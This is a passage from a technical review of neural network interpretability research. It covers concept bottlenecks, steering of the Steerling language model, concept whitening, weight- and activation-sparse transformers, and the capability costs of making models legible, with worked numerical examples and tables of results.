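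They tested this late in pretraining with 72 randomly chosen concepts. For each one, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and another language model scored the continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for writing quality. They combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

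| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, concept in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| 10 billion more tokens, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| The same with steering training, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

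Steering after pretraining brought out the concept slightly more strongly than the prompt did, but the writing was much worse than with the prompt and a little worse than with no steering. About a third of the concepts, typically less common ones, never activated at any steering strength. When the researchers added the vector for one of these concepts, the model's own detector for it stayed near zero throughout the text.

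This can happen because the model detects a concept with one set of weights and writes it with another. In the example, suppose the known head detects "sport" from the second number in *h*, while the vector for "sport" is (1, 0). Adding that vector changes *h* from (2, 1) to (3, 1) and raises the score of "goal" from 3 to 5. The second number is still 1, so the named part stays at 1.8. If the unknown part also stays the same, the residual rises from 0.7 to 2.7. The text becomes more about sport, but the explanation attributes the higher score to the residual. In Steerling, later layers can also transform the added vector before it reaches the detector.

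Madsen and colleagues attribute the failures to pretraining, which never added a concept's vector to the hidden state, so the model had not learned to respond to one.

Ismail and colleagues proposed manually setting the activations of unwanted concepts to zero, which works in their version without a residual. In the later version, the effect depends on whether the model recalculates the residual. For example, setting "sport" to zero lowers the score of "goal" from 3 to 1.2 if the residual stays fixed. If the model recalculates the residual, the residual's contribution rises by 1.8 and the score remains 3.

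To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract its vector from the hidden state and also lower the final score of every token that the vector promotes. They leave the other tokens alone, because subtracting the full effect would raise the scores of tokens whose scores the vector lowers. For a concept about publishing, these included unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Lowering chosen tokens' scores would work in an ordinary language model too, so successful suppression is weak evidence that Steerling relies on the concept.

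### Training the model to respond

In mid-training, the team taught Steerling to respond to steering. They prepared about 400 million tokens of text with concept labels on individual tokens, added each concept's vector at the tokens that expressed it, and used two new losses. One rewarded the known head for activating the concept, and the other rewarded the model for giving high probability to words characteristic of the concept. The losses were active only in four short phases near the start of mid-training.

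In a controlled comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained the model on another 10 billion tokens with and without these phases. Without any steering training, the concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.208. With the phases, it reached 1.244, a difference small enough to be noise. The phases made a larger difference to quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139. After steering training, the target concept activated in a single step.

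Full mid-training, on 150 billion tokens, gave a harmonic mean of 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 that the less trained model reached with the concept in its prompt. That figure is calculated from average scores, so it hides texts that express the concept well but read badly, or the reverse. When the researchers calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, it was 0.963, up from 0.843 after pretraining.

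The link between a concept's name and the model's behaviour thus had to be trained in several parts. The concept loss trained the model to detect the concept, and swapping in labels helped associate the concept's vector with the right words. The steering losses trained the model to respond when someone adds that vector. Some concepts never activated, which shows that success at one part does not guarantee success at the others.

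Successful steering also doesn't show that the model relies on the concept when nobody intervenes. Steerling's steering losses could simply have taught the model to respond to edits, as Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention loss did for an ordinary image network. A more direct test would remove one named concept's contribution while the model processes ordinary text, hold the residual fixed, and check whether predictions get worse mainly in passages about that concept.

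## Do constrained and ordinary networks learn the same solutions?

A network that responds to edits of its named concepts may still solve its task the way an ordinary network does. To find out, researchers have to compare the two networks' axes, algorithms and outputs directly.

### Turning a layer onto named concepts

Concept whitening comes closest to changing only a network's coordinates. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, introduced it as a replacement for batch normalisation, a standard layer that shifts and rescales each unit's activations but leaves the units correlated with one another. Whitening removes the correlations too. It computes

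ψ(*z*) = *W*(*z* − μ), with *W*ᵀ*W* = Σ⁻¹

where μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. A whitened layer stays uncorrelated under any rotation, so the method can choose the rotation *Q* that best lines up one axis with each named concept.

Suppose two units each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. After subtracting the mean, a picture of an airplane gives (2, 1) and a picture of a bed gives (1, 2). These vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Whitening shrinks the direction in which the units rise together and stretches the direction in which they differ. Measured along those two directions, the pictures are then at (1.58, −1.58) and (1.58, 1.58), which are at right angles. Rotating them by 45° puts the airplane at (2.24, 0) and the bed at (0, 2.24), so each picture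 activates a different unit. Every step is linear and reversible, so the layer holds the same information as before.

Most training steps lower the classification loss while *Q* stays fixed. Every 20 batches, the method adjusts only *Q*, to raise the average activation of each concept's example images along that concept's axis. The classification loss alone therefore trains the layers that produce the features, and the concept examples only select directions among those features. Predictions also don't have to pass through the named axes, since most axes in the layer have no name.

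The method still isn't a pure change of coordinates. A ReLU usually follows the normalisation layer, and rotating the ReLU's inputs changes what it removes, so the rest of the network has to adapt. Chen, Bei and Rudin trained each network for one more pass through Places365, a set of scene photographs. The table gives the percentage of scenes each network identified.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
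|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

The extra pass could by itself account for differences this small.

The geometry of the layer changed much more than the accuracy. In a ResNet-18 with seven named concepts, images of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 after whitening, compared with 0.74 in the ordinary network. Training an ordinary network to classify the concepts at that layer left the similarity at about 0.74, so learning to detect the concepts did not separate them. In the airplane example, however, whitening alone cut the similarity from 0.8 to 0 without changing what the layer contained, so the drop to 0.05 is not evidence that the network learned new features.

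An axis can represent a concept only as well as its layer can compute it. When Chen, Bei and Rudin whitened the second layer, the images that ranked highest on the "airplane" axis were mostly white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed". In deeper layers, the photograph ranked higher for "bed" than for "airplane". Real concepts also tend to occur together, as airplanes and skies do, and Chen, Bei and Rudin acknowledge that removing every correlation may be too strict for some tasks.

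### What probes find in an ordinary network

If a concept bottleneck also only chose new axes, an ordinary network would contain the same concepts along directions that mix several units. A linear probe can check this because it predicts a concept from a weighted sum of a trained network's activations, and rotating the layer doesn't change how accurate such a prediction can be. Koh and colleagues trained probes on their standard networks and compared the probes with the concept units of their bottleneck models.

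| Task | Error of bottleneck units | Error of probes |
|---|---|---|
| Knee concepts (root-mean-square error) | 0.53–0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bird concepts (share wrong) | 3.1–3.4% | 9.3% |

A rotation can't explain this gap. The bottlenecks' entire encoder was trained with the concept labels, while the probes could use only what the standard networks had learned for their own task.

But a probe can fail even when the information is present. Birds of a species share their concept labels, so knowing the species is enough to look up all 112 concepts. The standard network predicted the right species 82.5% of the time. Looking up the concepts of its predicted species would therefore give a lower error than the probe's 9.3%, unless its wrong predictions differed from the right species on more than half of the concepts on average. That is unlikely because networks mostly confuse similar birds. The standard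 network probably held the concepts in a form that a linear probe could not read. This lookup wouldn't work for the knee labels, which can differ between patients with the same grade, so the standard network may have discarded knee detail that was unnecessary for its task.

### Translating between a sparse and a dense model

Comparing two networks' algorithms takes more than reading out their concepts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI started with an already trained dense language model, then trained a weight-sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two. A bridge sits before every attention block and every MLP. Its encoder applies a linear map to the dense model's activations and keeps only the largest values, which gives activations for the sparse model. Its decoder uses another linear map to turn sparse-model activations into dense-model ones.

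Training adds three losses to the sparse model's usual prediction loss. One penalises translation errors in both directions. The other two use hybrids, in which one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers. These two losses penalise differences between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. With *L* layers there are 2^*L* ways to mix the two models, and training covers only those with a single switch.

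Bridges let researchers convert an edit to one readable channel of the sparse model into an edit to the dense model. Suppose a channel is 1 for double quotation marks and −1 for single ones, and the decoder maps an increase of 1 in this channel to a change of (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) in the dense activations. Changing the channel from 1 to −1 then adds (−1.0, 0.6, −0.4) to the dense activations. This edit changes all the dense units that represent the type of quotation mark together, even if there are many of them.

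Gao and colleagues tried two such edits on a four-layer dense model, using hand-picked channels that seemed important and readable. In the first, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They moved the quote-type channel toward its value for a single quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of writing a single mark rose steeply.

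The second prompt ended in `return True`, after which the model should start a new line, whereas after `while True` it should write a colon. The chosen channel was strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Moving it toward its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. Gao and colleagues interpret this weaker effect as a partial edit. The dense model may also use information about the line that this channel does not carry.

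Both edits show that the dense model contains directions that affect the right predictions. They are weaker evidence that the two models run the same algorithm, because training rewarded the sparse model for matching this dense model at every bridge. Sun and Toneva's use of linear maps to tell sorting from counting was informative because those networks weren't trained to match each other. A sparse model trained alone might solve the same tasks differently. Even in a bridged pair, the blocks between two bridges could reach matching results by different steps.

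### Models that never trained together

The attack on the bracket circuit avoids this problem. The sparse model makes errors on long nested lists because it averages over the context, and Gao and colleagues found that similarly capable dense models made the same errors. An algorithm that kept an exact count would not be affected by the list's length, so the errors suggest that the dense models also average. But the dense models might instead fail because attention in any transformer covers more tokens in a longer text, or because long nested lists are rare in the training data. To confirm that the dense models average, someone would have to find the averaging inside them.

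Gao and colleagues also report that the tokens sparse models predict badly are mostly the ones dense models predict badly. They call this preliminary evidence of similar behaviour, but it is weak evidence of similar algorithms, because much of a token's difficulty comes from the text. The name of a new variable could be almost anything, while the colon after `while True` is nearly certain, so any competent model will predict the colon better, whatever its method. It would help to know whether sparse and dense models agree on which tokens are hard more closely than two dense models with different designs do.

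Sheng and Fu trained a dense logic model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. In one example, where a model has to prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" from *p* and *q*, the circuits in the two models work in roughly the same way. Attention selects information from earlier in the text and writes it to the residual stream, and later MLPs raise the scores of the right proof commands. But the two models use different components to do this. When Sheng and Fu ranked individual weights by importance, the models' top-ranked connections did not overlap, and their top ten attention heads overlapped about as little as random choices would.

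The algorithms could be the same despite these low overlaps. Shuffling the heads within a layer leaves a network's function unchanged but would destroy its overlap with the original, so heads in the same position in two models need not correspond. The shared route is a more meaningful similarity, though it is so general that many algorithms could follow it.

### Birds on the wrong background

Differences in behaviour are easier to establish, because a test can separate cues that normally occur together. Koh and colleagues built such a test, TravelingBirds, by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In training, each species appeared in its own type of place, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the places among the species. The table shows the percentage of birds misidentified in this test alongside the earlier results on the original photographs.

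| Model | Original photographs | Shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5 | 62.7 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 48.2 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 49.6 |
| Independent | 24.0 | 48.2 |

The standard network went from best to worst. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so each concept appears on several types of background. The background still determines every concept in training, because it determines the species. But to detect black wings from backgrounds alone, a network would have to learn which background was assigned to each black-winged species, whereas it could detect them from wing colour with a single rule. The concept labels therefore make the shortcut harder to learn but don't remove it, which is consistent with the error still being close to half.

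The test leaves out the network that learned the concepts as a side task, so some of the improvement may come from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help. If the list included habitats, the network could even use the background to predict the habitat, and the habitat to predict the answer.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) repeats the test with newer designs. On shuffled backgrounds, ordinary concept bottlenecks and two variants were more accurate than MixCEM, the design the paper proposes. The paper suggests that this is because they use a fixed representation for each concept, which leaves less room for background cues than the vectors in concept embedding models. But when the concept list was incomplete, MixCEM was more accurate than all of them. Resistance to misleading backgrounds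 thus seems to depend on both the constraint and having enough concepts.

Bottlenecks are not more stable in general, either. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard classifier with a concept bottleneck built on the same pretrained network. The researchers started with pictures on which the two models agreed, used an image generator to switch attributes on or off, and counted how often these edits changed each model's prediction. On birds, the bottleneck's predictions changed more often at every strength of edit, but the difference was statistically clear only when the researchers switched five of the 15 concepts. On an easier task with ten classes, both models hardly ever changed their predictions.

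The pattern was different when Zhang and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes. The bottleneck withstood changes to the generator's general input better than the standard classifier did, but it was more vulnerable to changes in the concepts. The pretrained network stayed frozen in these experiments, so the differences come from the concept layer and the head, not from features the bottleneck caused the network to learn. All the pictures were generated, and real photographs might give different results.

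### When a missing concept sets the others at odds

A concept list can also conflict with the way the data are organised. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who think the Earth is flat and describe each place by its distances from the North and South Poles. When they travel over the surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. If they go down into the ocean, both distances can shrink together, which they can't explain without the concept of depth.

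Let *Z* be the similarity between two named concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to a third direction, found in the network's activations without labels. The three are frustrated if *Z* and *S*₁*S*₂ have opposite signs. Here the concepts are two distances and the third direction represents depth. Greater depth reduces both distances, so *S*₁ and *S*₂ are negative and their product is positive. The positive product suggests that the two distances should rise and fall together, but *Z* is negative, so the three are frustrated.

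Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that a classifier can reach with only the named concepts. A case with one named concept shows how a hidden one can interfere. Suppose the answer is yes when *x* + *h* + noise is positive. The named concept *x* has a variance of 1, and the hidden concept is *h* = *cx* + *e*, where *e* and the noise are independent and each have a variance of 0.5. The best accuracy from *x* alone is then

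1/2 + arctan(1 + *c*)/π

This is 81% if *h* reinforces *x* (*c* = 0.5) and 65% if *h* opposes *x* (*c* = −0.5). A network that also receives *h* can reach 87% and 78%, respectively, so its drop is only about half as large (9 percentage points instead of 16).

In 600 simulated datasets, frustration (conflict between hidden concepts and the named ones) lowered the accuracy of concept bottlenecks. It also made their concept predictions less accurate and distorted the correlations between those predictions. Ordinary networks showed no clear difference between data with this conflict and data in which the hidden concepts reinforced the named ones. The two kinds of network therefore behave differently for a reason that average concept accuracy would not reveal.

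Detecting frustration in a real network is harder. Parisini and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity did not work, so they trained a separate classifier and weighted each direction by how much moving along it changes the classifier's score, averaged over inputs near the decision boundary. This measure detected frustration in the simulations. But it would always give zero with a perfectly linear classifier, because each direction would either raise the score or lower it, and the signs could never conflict. The measure therefore depends on how nonlinear the classifier is, even though the best classifier for the simulated data is linear.

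They also tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns. In the sarcasm task, the named concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. In both tasks, adding the missing concept to the bottleneck reduced the measured frustration between the original two concepts, with a p-value of 0.049. This is weak evidence, because each comparison used ten overlapping training sets. The pretrained networks that supplied the activations also stayed fixed, so only the directions the bottleneck assigned to its concepts could change. The experiments therefore don't test whether a missing concept changes the features a network learns from scratch.

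## Capability costs and legibility as models grow

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop ProtoPNet and concept whitening, argued in 2019 that people too readily assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability. With a finite dataset, many different models usually come within a small margin of the lowest error. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model, and a designer who looks for one may not lose any accuracy.

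Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling, rely on this argument. They cite studies showing that Rashomon sets are large in practice and that models with nearly identical accuracy can have contradictory explanations. The same input feature can count for a prediction in one model and against it in another. An explanation of a finished network therefore describes one arbitrary member of the set. Fixing a list of concepts before training narrows the choice of model.

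The opposing view is that a constraint can remove the solutions that work best. In their survey of readable language models, Gao and colleagues call this cost an alignment tax, and note that models readable by construction were historically too limited for complex language tasks. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect some cost. Every constrained network also belongs to the larger group of unconstrained ones, so the lowest training loss in the constrained group can't be lower than the lowest in the larger group. The two are equal only if the constraint leaves at least one of the best solutions in place. (On new data, a constraint can still help, as the concept layer did with the knee X-rays.)

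Both views can be right about different tasks. Rudin was mainly concerned with high-stakes decisions based on tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of past convictions, where a few short rules can use most of the available information. Predicting text on any subject takes far more knowledge, and a Rashomon set can be enormous without containing a model that a person could read. Even if a readable solution exists, it may be impractical to find through training. The survey gives the example of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put a learned curve on every connection. These curves are easy to plot, but larger versions of the networks often train less stably and perform worse than ordinary networks.

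### Multiplying by zero

Weight sparsity has the largest known compute overhead. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Much of this could be wasted arithmetic. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the multiplications have no effect on the result, but a graphics processor (GPU) normally performs them anyway.

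Skipping the zeros is difficult on a GPU. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers, and only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of the maximum size, 128 × 256, holds about 33 nonzero weights among 32,768, scattered without any pattern. The flexible circuits can skip the zeros but are about 16 times slower per operation, so on arithmetic alone they would finish sooner once fewer than 6% of weights were nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they finish sooner only below about 1%, presumably because collecting scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

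Some GPUs can run faster when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed and usually gained less in practice. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not match dense hardware, because it would need extra wiring to carry each weight from an arbitrary position to the right circuit.

Each training step involves three large multiplications per layer, which take similar amounts of work in a dense network. One computes the layer's outputs, one passes the error signal back through the layer, and one calculates how each weight should change. Sparse weights could reduce the work in the first two, but the third still multiplies two dense matrices, because its result is used to determine which zeroed weights should become nonzero again. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only about three times faster.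 The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, including those set to zero, and learning suffered when the researchers discarded most of these averages.

Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could make their method considerably more efficient. But they conclude that it can't produce a frontier model that is readable, or fully explain one that already exists.

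### More width, same number of connections

In a network of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and the loss higher. Gao and colleagues found that widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same could make circuits smaller and the loss lower.

Suppose a network has a million nonzero weights. Doubling its width gives it about four times as many places to put them, so the position of each weight can carry about two more bits of information (log₂ 4 = 2), and the same million weights can express more functions. The weights are also spread over twice as many neurons, so each neuron has half as many connections on average and is easier to trace.

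The improvement requires no additional nonzero weights, but it does require more computation. On a GPU that multiplies by the zeros, doubling the width roughly quadruples the work. Longer training, the other usual way to improve a model, lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

So far, sparse models have stayed readable only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with ten million nonzero weights needs ten billion weights in total, more than Steerling has. It would still have less than a tenth as many nonzero weights as a dense model with 124 million parameters.

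Gao and colleagues therefore propose more limited uses. Researchers could train readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for circuit patterns that also occur in stronger models. They could also train a sparse model to match a dense one on just a narrow subject, such as deception. Even under optimistic assumptions, the team expects circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and these circuits may have no simple description.

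### A cheaper kind of sparsity

Making activations sparse reduces capability less. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that rewrites the input to every MLP block as a combination of a few feature directions, chosen from a list much longer than the number of dimensions. Storing and searching such a list at every layer would be slow, so the model calculates each direction from the feature's number when needed.

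The model computes each feature's direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each coordinate of the direction has its own fixed selection of digit positions, and the model counts the ones in those positions. An even count makes the coordinate 1/√*d* and an odd count makes it −1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first and last digits has two ones and is positive. A coordinate that uses only the first digit has a single one and is negative. With well-chosen selections, any two directions are nearly at right angles, with an overlap below 0.05 when *d* is 2,048. The directions are fixed before training, so the network has to learn what to use each one for.

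Mack and colleagues estimate that this model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model with a similar loss. This is consistent with the product of the two overheads they measured.

| Parameters | Extra training text | Extra time per token | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million | 9.4× | 1.47× | 13.8× |
| 1.3 billion | 6.7× | 1.22× | 8.2× |

The overhead is smaller for the larger model, but size may not be the reason. Both sparse models were trained on 20 billion tokens, so the larger one had much less text relative to its size. The dense model it was compared with was trained on only 3 billion tokens, about two per parameter, which is far fewer than normal for such models. The overhead might rise again with longer training.

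The extra compute had mixed effects on readability. Mack and colleagues' features were slightly better at detecting known concepts than those that sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for extracting features, found in dense models (0.802 against 0.786 for the better autoencoder). But they scored lower on a test of how well a language model can explain when each feature is active (0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891 for the autoencoders). The attention blocks still read the ordinary dense residual stream. Adding the bottleneck there gave a similar loss but made the features less interpretable.

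### Four families at equal compute

Madsen and colleagues tested whether a concept layer reduces a language model's capability more as the model grows. They compared four families of models. Two had no concept layer: one was autoregressive (predicting each token from those before it) and the other was a diffusion model like Steerling. The other two used the same designs with Steerling's concept layer added.

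For each family, they chose four compute budgets. At each budget they trained four to six models of different sizes, giving the larger ones less text so that each run used about the same compute. Very small models lack capacity and very large ones get too little text, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. They estimated this lowest loss, *L*\*, by fitting a curve to the runs, then fitted a power law across the budgets:

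*L*\* = *aC*^α

where *C* is compute. The more negative α is, the faster the loss falls. A second formula, fitted to all the runs, estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table shows both estimates with their 90% intervals.

| Family | α | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
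| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer causes a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. But this offset is in the exponent α, so the loss gap changes with compute. For the autoregressive models, the exponents differ by 0.010, which means each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept model's loss by about 2.3% relative to the ordinary model's (10^−0.010 = 0.977). For the diffusion models, the relative reduction is about 4.3%. If these trends continued, the concept models would eventually reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones.

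The concept layer seems unlikely to cause this, because with the residual in place, the layer doesn't let the model express anything new. The lower estimates of the remaining loss are implausible for the same reason, and their intervals are very wide.

Madsen and colleagues give a better explanation, which is that all the models use the same list of concepts. This handicaps the smallest models and makes the slope look steeper. In a model with 9 million ordinary parameters, the concept layer makes up 89% of the total. By the paper's formulas, it nearly triples the compute needed per token, so the same compute budget covers only about a third as much text. With 1.5 billion ordinary parameters, the layer adds about 10%. The fitted slope combines this overhead with the effect of the added losses, so the shrinking overhead hides any harm from those losses that might grow with size.

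The loss gap between matching families at each budget would measure the penalty more directly. Madsen and colleagues plot the losses but base their conclusion on the exponents. The ordinary and concept families share only two exact budgets (10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations), and a third pair is close, at 1.0 and 1.1 × 10²⁰. The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists for these runs differ by a factor of about 50, and the matching ones by about ten. The exponents show no sign of a growing penalty over that range, but they don't measure how large the penalty is or show what happens at much larger scales.

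The concept layer also changed how the optimal model size grew with compute, *C*. The optimal number of parameters grew as *C*^0.528 in the ordinary autoregressive family and as *C*^0.621 with concepts. With a thousandfold increase in compute, the optimal model would be 38 times as large in the ordinary family and 73 times as large with concepts. Madsen and colleagues call this shift small, but anyone planning a large training run would need to account for it.

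### Steerling has no ordinary twin

The fitted curves forecast a loss of 2.61 for the full 8-billion-parameter Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The gap of 0.11 nats means the model gave correct tokens about 10% less probability, on a geometric average, than forecast. This is a fairly good prediction for a model trained with about 250 times as much compute as the largest runs in the study, and it is closer than the 2.25 that a simple power law predicted. But the curves were fitted to smaller concept models, so they show that the loss of such models is predictable without showing how much the concept layer raises it. To measure that increase, Guide Labs would have to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same text.

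Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with other companies' models. The table gives average scores before and after instruction tuning, which finetunes a model to answer requests. The two columns use different sets of tests, so a model's two scores cannot be compared with each other.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
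| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before tuning, Steerling was about 6 points below the average of the other six models, all of which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes from one school mathematics test, GSM8K, on which it scored 44.4 while they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Without that test, Steerling averaged 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. After tuning, Steerling was about 12 points below the average of the five models with reported scores.

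The concept layer may have little to do with these gaps. The other models had more compute and different training text, and most are autoregressive. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, scored 10 points higher before tuning, so diffusion alone doesn't prevent a higher score, but LLaDA also used more compute. Steerling's developers also made mistakes unrelated to legibility. They included little mathematics or code in pretraining, and late in the run they masked so much of the text that the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Correcting these problems in mid-training raised Steerling's average on a similar set of tests by 10 points, more than its 6-point gap with the other models. The benchmarks therefore show that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but they can't show how much the layer itself lowers scores, if at all.

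### Removing the residual

One test by Madsen and colleagues does isolate a drop in capability. They trained a model with 1.5 billion ordinary parameters both with and without the residual. The loss was higher without it from the start and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a passage, accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

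This version still kept the unknown concepts alongside the named ones. The unknown concepts shared only 256 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, and that limit may have caused some of the harm. More directions might have reduced the harm, but the extra information would then have passed through unnamed concepts.

Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because they could not tell how the loss of capability would grow at larger scales. Their comparison of four families therefore measures the capability lost by adding a concept layer that information can bypass. They did not repeat the comparison without the residual, so it is unknown how much capability large models would lose if their predictions depended entirely on the concepts.

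### Accuracy that does not come from the concepts

In smaller image models, a small loss of capability can be misleading when a side channel is open. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, run a model twice on each input, first normally and then with the side channel's contents replaced by values that don't depend on the input. In the second run, only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60%, and the other 400 answers depended on the side channel.

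In one task, a model sees two handwritten digits and gives their sum. The concepts are the digits, so they fully determine the answer. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side channel, even when their heads could have calculated the sum from the concepts. The training loss did not favor either path.

Debot and Marra then added a penalty for differences between the two runs. With this penalty, models whose heads were flexible enough reached high accuracy without relying on the side channel. This fits Rudin's argument, since an accurate and readable solution existed, although ordinary training had not found it.

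When the head is too simple, the side channel can do part of the calculation. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts contain all the necessary information, but a linear head can't compute the answer from them alone. Its scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) always have the same total as its scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it can't put the first two above a threshold and the other two below it. If one unlabelled unit in the side channel detects "first but not second" and another detects "second but not first", the head only has to add them. On the digit task, models with linear heads were accurate when they depended on the side channel and inaccurate when they didn't.

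The penalty can reduce accuracy only slightly even when the concepts are incomplete. Debot and Marra trained linear-headed models to judge whether a celebrity in a photograph is young. The most accurate model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights belonged to unlabelled units in the first model and to concepts such as grey hair in the second. Stronger penalties made models more independent of the side channel but reduced accuracy more.

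Debot and Marra also tried randomly switching off the side channel during training, much as Steerling's developers do with the residual. This made predictions more independent of the side channel, but only to the extent possible without reducing accuracy. The same two-run test would show how far Steerling's predictions depend on named concepts. It would involve replacing the residual and the unknown concepts with values unrelated to the text and counting how often the model's most likely next token changes.

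A concept layer can also leave accuracy intact because it does not constrain anything. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examines designs in which one matrix, *W*_c, turns an image's features *f*(*x*) into concept values and a second, *W*_f, turns those values into class scores. The scores are *W*_f*W*_c*f*(*x*), and the product *W*_f*W*_c is a single matrix. With 100 classes, 100 concepts that measure independent directions are enough to reproduce any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues got more than 85% accuracy on 100 classes of photographs using random strings of letters as concepts, and similar accuracy using terms from Roman law.

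Tapli and colleagues propose adding a ReLU to the part that computes the concepts, which removes the algebraic shortcut by keeping the matrices from merging into one. Graded concept values can still leak information. They also recommend replacing the concepts with a meaningless list, which serves the same purpose as Park's shuffled labels. If accuracy stays the same after the replacement, a small accuracy loss with the real concepts doesn't show how much capability is lost by making the network legible.

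### Do larger models become easier to read?

Elhage and colleagues' SoLU models gave an early reason to doubt that legibility gains persist as models grow, because the gain in readable neurons was much smaller in the largest model. Guide Labs reports the opposite trend for its concept models. Madsen and colleagues tracked the four measures they use for Steerling: the concept loss, the overlap between named and unknown concepts, the concepts' share of each prediction, and the match between a concept's name and the words it promotes. All four improved with compute in both concept families.

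Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation between models. Fitting the effects of model size and training text separately raised this to between 62% and 94%. Larger models detected concepts better and kept named and unknown concepts more distinct, while more text improved the match between names and words. A designer with a fixed budget therefore can't get the best result on all four measures at once.

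These trends provide little evidence about whether large models in general are easier to understand, because the measures apply only to models with this concept layer and can't be compared with results from ordinary models. One measure, the concepts' share of predictions, also counts the unknown concepts.

Two formulas for forecasting the 8-billion-parameter model also disagreed about how much its named and unknown concepts would overlap. The formula based on compute alone predicted an overlap of 2.16. The actual value was 1.55, which matches Guide Labs's statement that overlap was better than predicted and the other three measures landed close to their predictions. The more detailed formula fitted the small models much better, explaining 94% of their variation in overlap, but it predicted 0.62 for the large model, so the actual overlap was about two and a half times that forecast.

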